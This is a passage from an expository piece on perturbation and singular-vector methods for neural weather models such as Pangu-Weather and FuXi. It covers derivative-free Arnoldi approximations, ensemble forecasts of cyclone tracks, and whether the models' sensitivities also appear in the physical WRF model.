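The perturbations differed greatly between cyclones. For Typhoon Chan-hom, most of the perturbation was near the centre, and that part had the largest effect on the track when applied alone. For Maysak and Chanthu, the parts far from the centre had more effect. In all three, the full perturbation shifted the track much further than any single part.

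### Pangu-Weather without derivatives

A forecasting centre may have a model that it can run but not differentiate. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, approximate singular vectors from ordinary forecasts alone. For a unit vector v, they run the model from x + hv and from x, and take the difference

I(v) = T(x + hv) − T(x)

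as an approximation to hJv. A forecast turns one atmospheric state into another of the same kind, so this difference can serve as the starting point for the next perturbation. The method removes the parts of it that lie along earlier perturbations, scales the rest to unit length and runs the model again. After m runs it has a small m × m matrix that describes how the m directions affect one another, and it computes the singular vectors of that matrix.

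The 2 × 2 greenhouse matrix [[5, 1], [−2, 3]] illustrates the steps if we treat its inputs and outputs as the same two variables. Starting from (1, 0), the first run gives (5, −2). Its component along (1, 0) is 5, so the first estimate of the largest singular value is 5. Scaling the remainder (0, −2) gives the next direction, (0, −1), and the second run gives (−1, −3). The small matrix is now [[5, −1], [2, 3]], and its largest singular value, 5.390, equals that of the original matrix. With millions of variables, the method stops long before it has tried every direction. It also discards any part of the output that lies outside the directions tried so far, so it can miss the strongest growth.

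Winkler and Denhard applied this to the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, another neural forecasting model, every day from December 2024 to February 2025. They perturbed about 13 million variables north of 35° and built 96 directions from random noise. Slightly less than a third of the singular values were above 1, which indicates growth. The leading perturbations grew from the first forecast step, whereas random noise shrank sharply in that step and took about four days to return to its original size. The leading perturbations all grew at similar rates, which Winkler and Denhard attribute to the small number of directions.

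### Perturbations for ensembles

Forecasters use these perturbations mainly to estimate uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the spread between them indicates how far to trust the forecast. ECMWF runs 50 perturbed forecasts of a model with about a billion variables, so random perturbations could easily miss the unstable directions. The forecasts would then stay too close together, and their spread would understate the uncertainty. ECMWF therefore combines perturbations from a set of parallel analyses with the leading 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics and a few for tropical regions. It computes the singular vectors over a 48-hour window using the energy metric.

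Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A Synergistic Approach*, used CNOPs in the same role. The first is the ordinary CNOP, and each later one does the most damage among the perturbations orthogonal to all the earlier ones. They computed 15 for FuXi with a 12-hour window, and added and subtracted each to get 30 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed one. (Subtracting a CNOP is a convenience here. As the El Niño model showed, the opposite of a nonlinear optimum need not be one.)

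In 91 forecasts of 62 cyclones, the average track of this ensemble was up to 32% more accurate than that of ECMWF's 51-member ensemble. Its whole predicted distribution of positions scored up to 29% better. The two systems were about equal in the first 12 hours. ECMWF's ensemble was slightly better at separating places a cyclone would strike from places it would miss.

The comparison changes both the forecasting model and the perturbations, so it cannot show how much the CNOPs contributed. Cyclones in ECMWF's forecasts moved too slowly on average, while those in FuXi's did not. This kind of bias probably comes from the model. Running FuXi with the same number of singular vectors or random perturbations would separate the two effects.

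### When a network and a physical model agree

A large change in a forecast does not necessarily mean the network is at fault, because the real atmosphere is also unstable. To test this, Pu and colleagues added FuXi's perturbations to the starting state of WRF, a widely used regional model that solves physical equations. Chanthu's track again shifted by more than 1,400 km, and similar pressure patterns developed. The forecast worsened slightly less than in FuXi, but more than with any other perturbation they tried in WRF. The ranking was the same for the other eleven cyclones.

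This is strong evidence that FuXi's sensitivity is largely physical. But Pu and colleagues did not run the search on WRF, so the damage the perturbations do there is only a lower bound on WRF's worst case. Their claim that the result confirms "physical optimality" suggests that these perturbations are the worst possible ones for WRF, which the result doesn't show.

The check also covers only the perturbations that the network's own search proposes. Suppose three perturbations of equal size have these effects on a single forecast value:

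| Perturbation | Change in the network's forecast | Change in the physical model's forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 8 |

A search that maximises the change in the network's forecast finds A, where the network is most nearly right. B is a false sensitivity, which a test in the physical model would expose if the search found it. C is a real instability that the network lacks, which makes the network look more stable. A search on the network alone will not find C, so the search must use the physical model or, as in Sun's work on neural operators, the difference between the physical model and the network.

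Pangu-Weather appears to have a defect like C, judging by a 2023 study by Selz and Craig that Winkler and Denhard cite. The study compared Pangu-Weather with the German weather service's physical model. The physical model strongly amplified very small errors (the "butterfly effect"), while in Pangu-Weather the growth rate did not depend on the size of the error. The practical importance of this difference is disputed, because larger errors in the analysis may swamp the tiny ones.

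Pu and colleagues' search was also less likely to find false sensitivities like B, because it removed everything smaller than 200 km from the gradient and did not perturb the surface variables. This excluded the fine-grained patterns that cause image classifiers to mislabel images. An unfiltered search might find a perturbation that does more damage to FuXi's forecast but has no effect in WRF.
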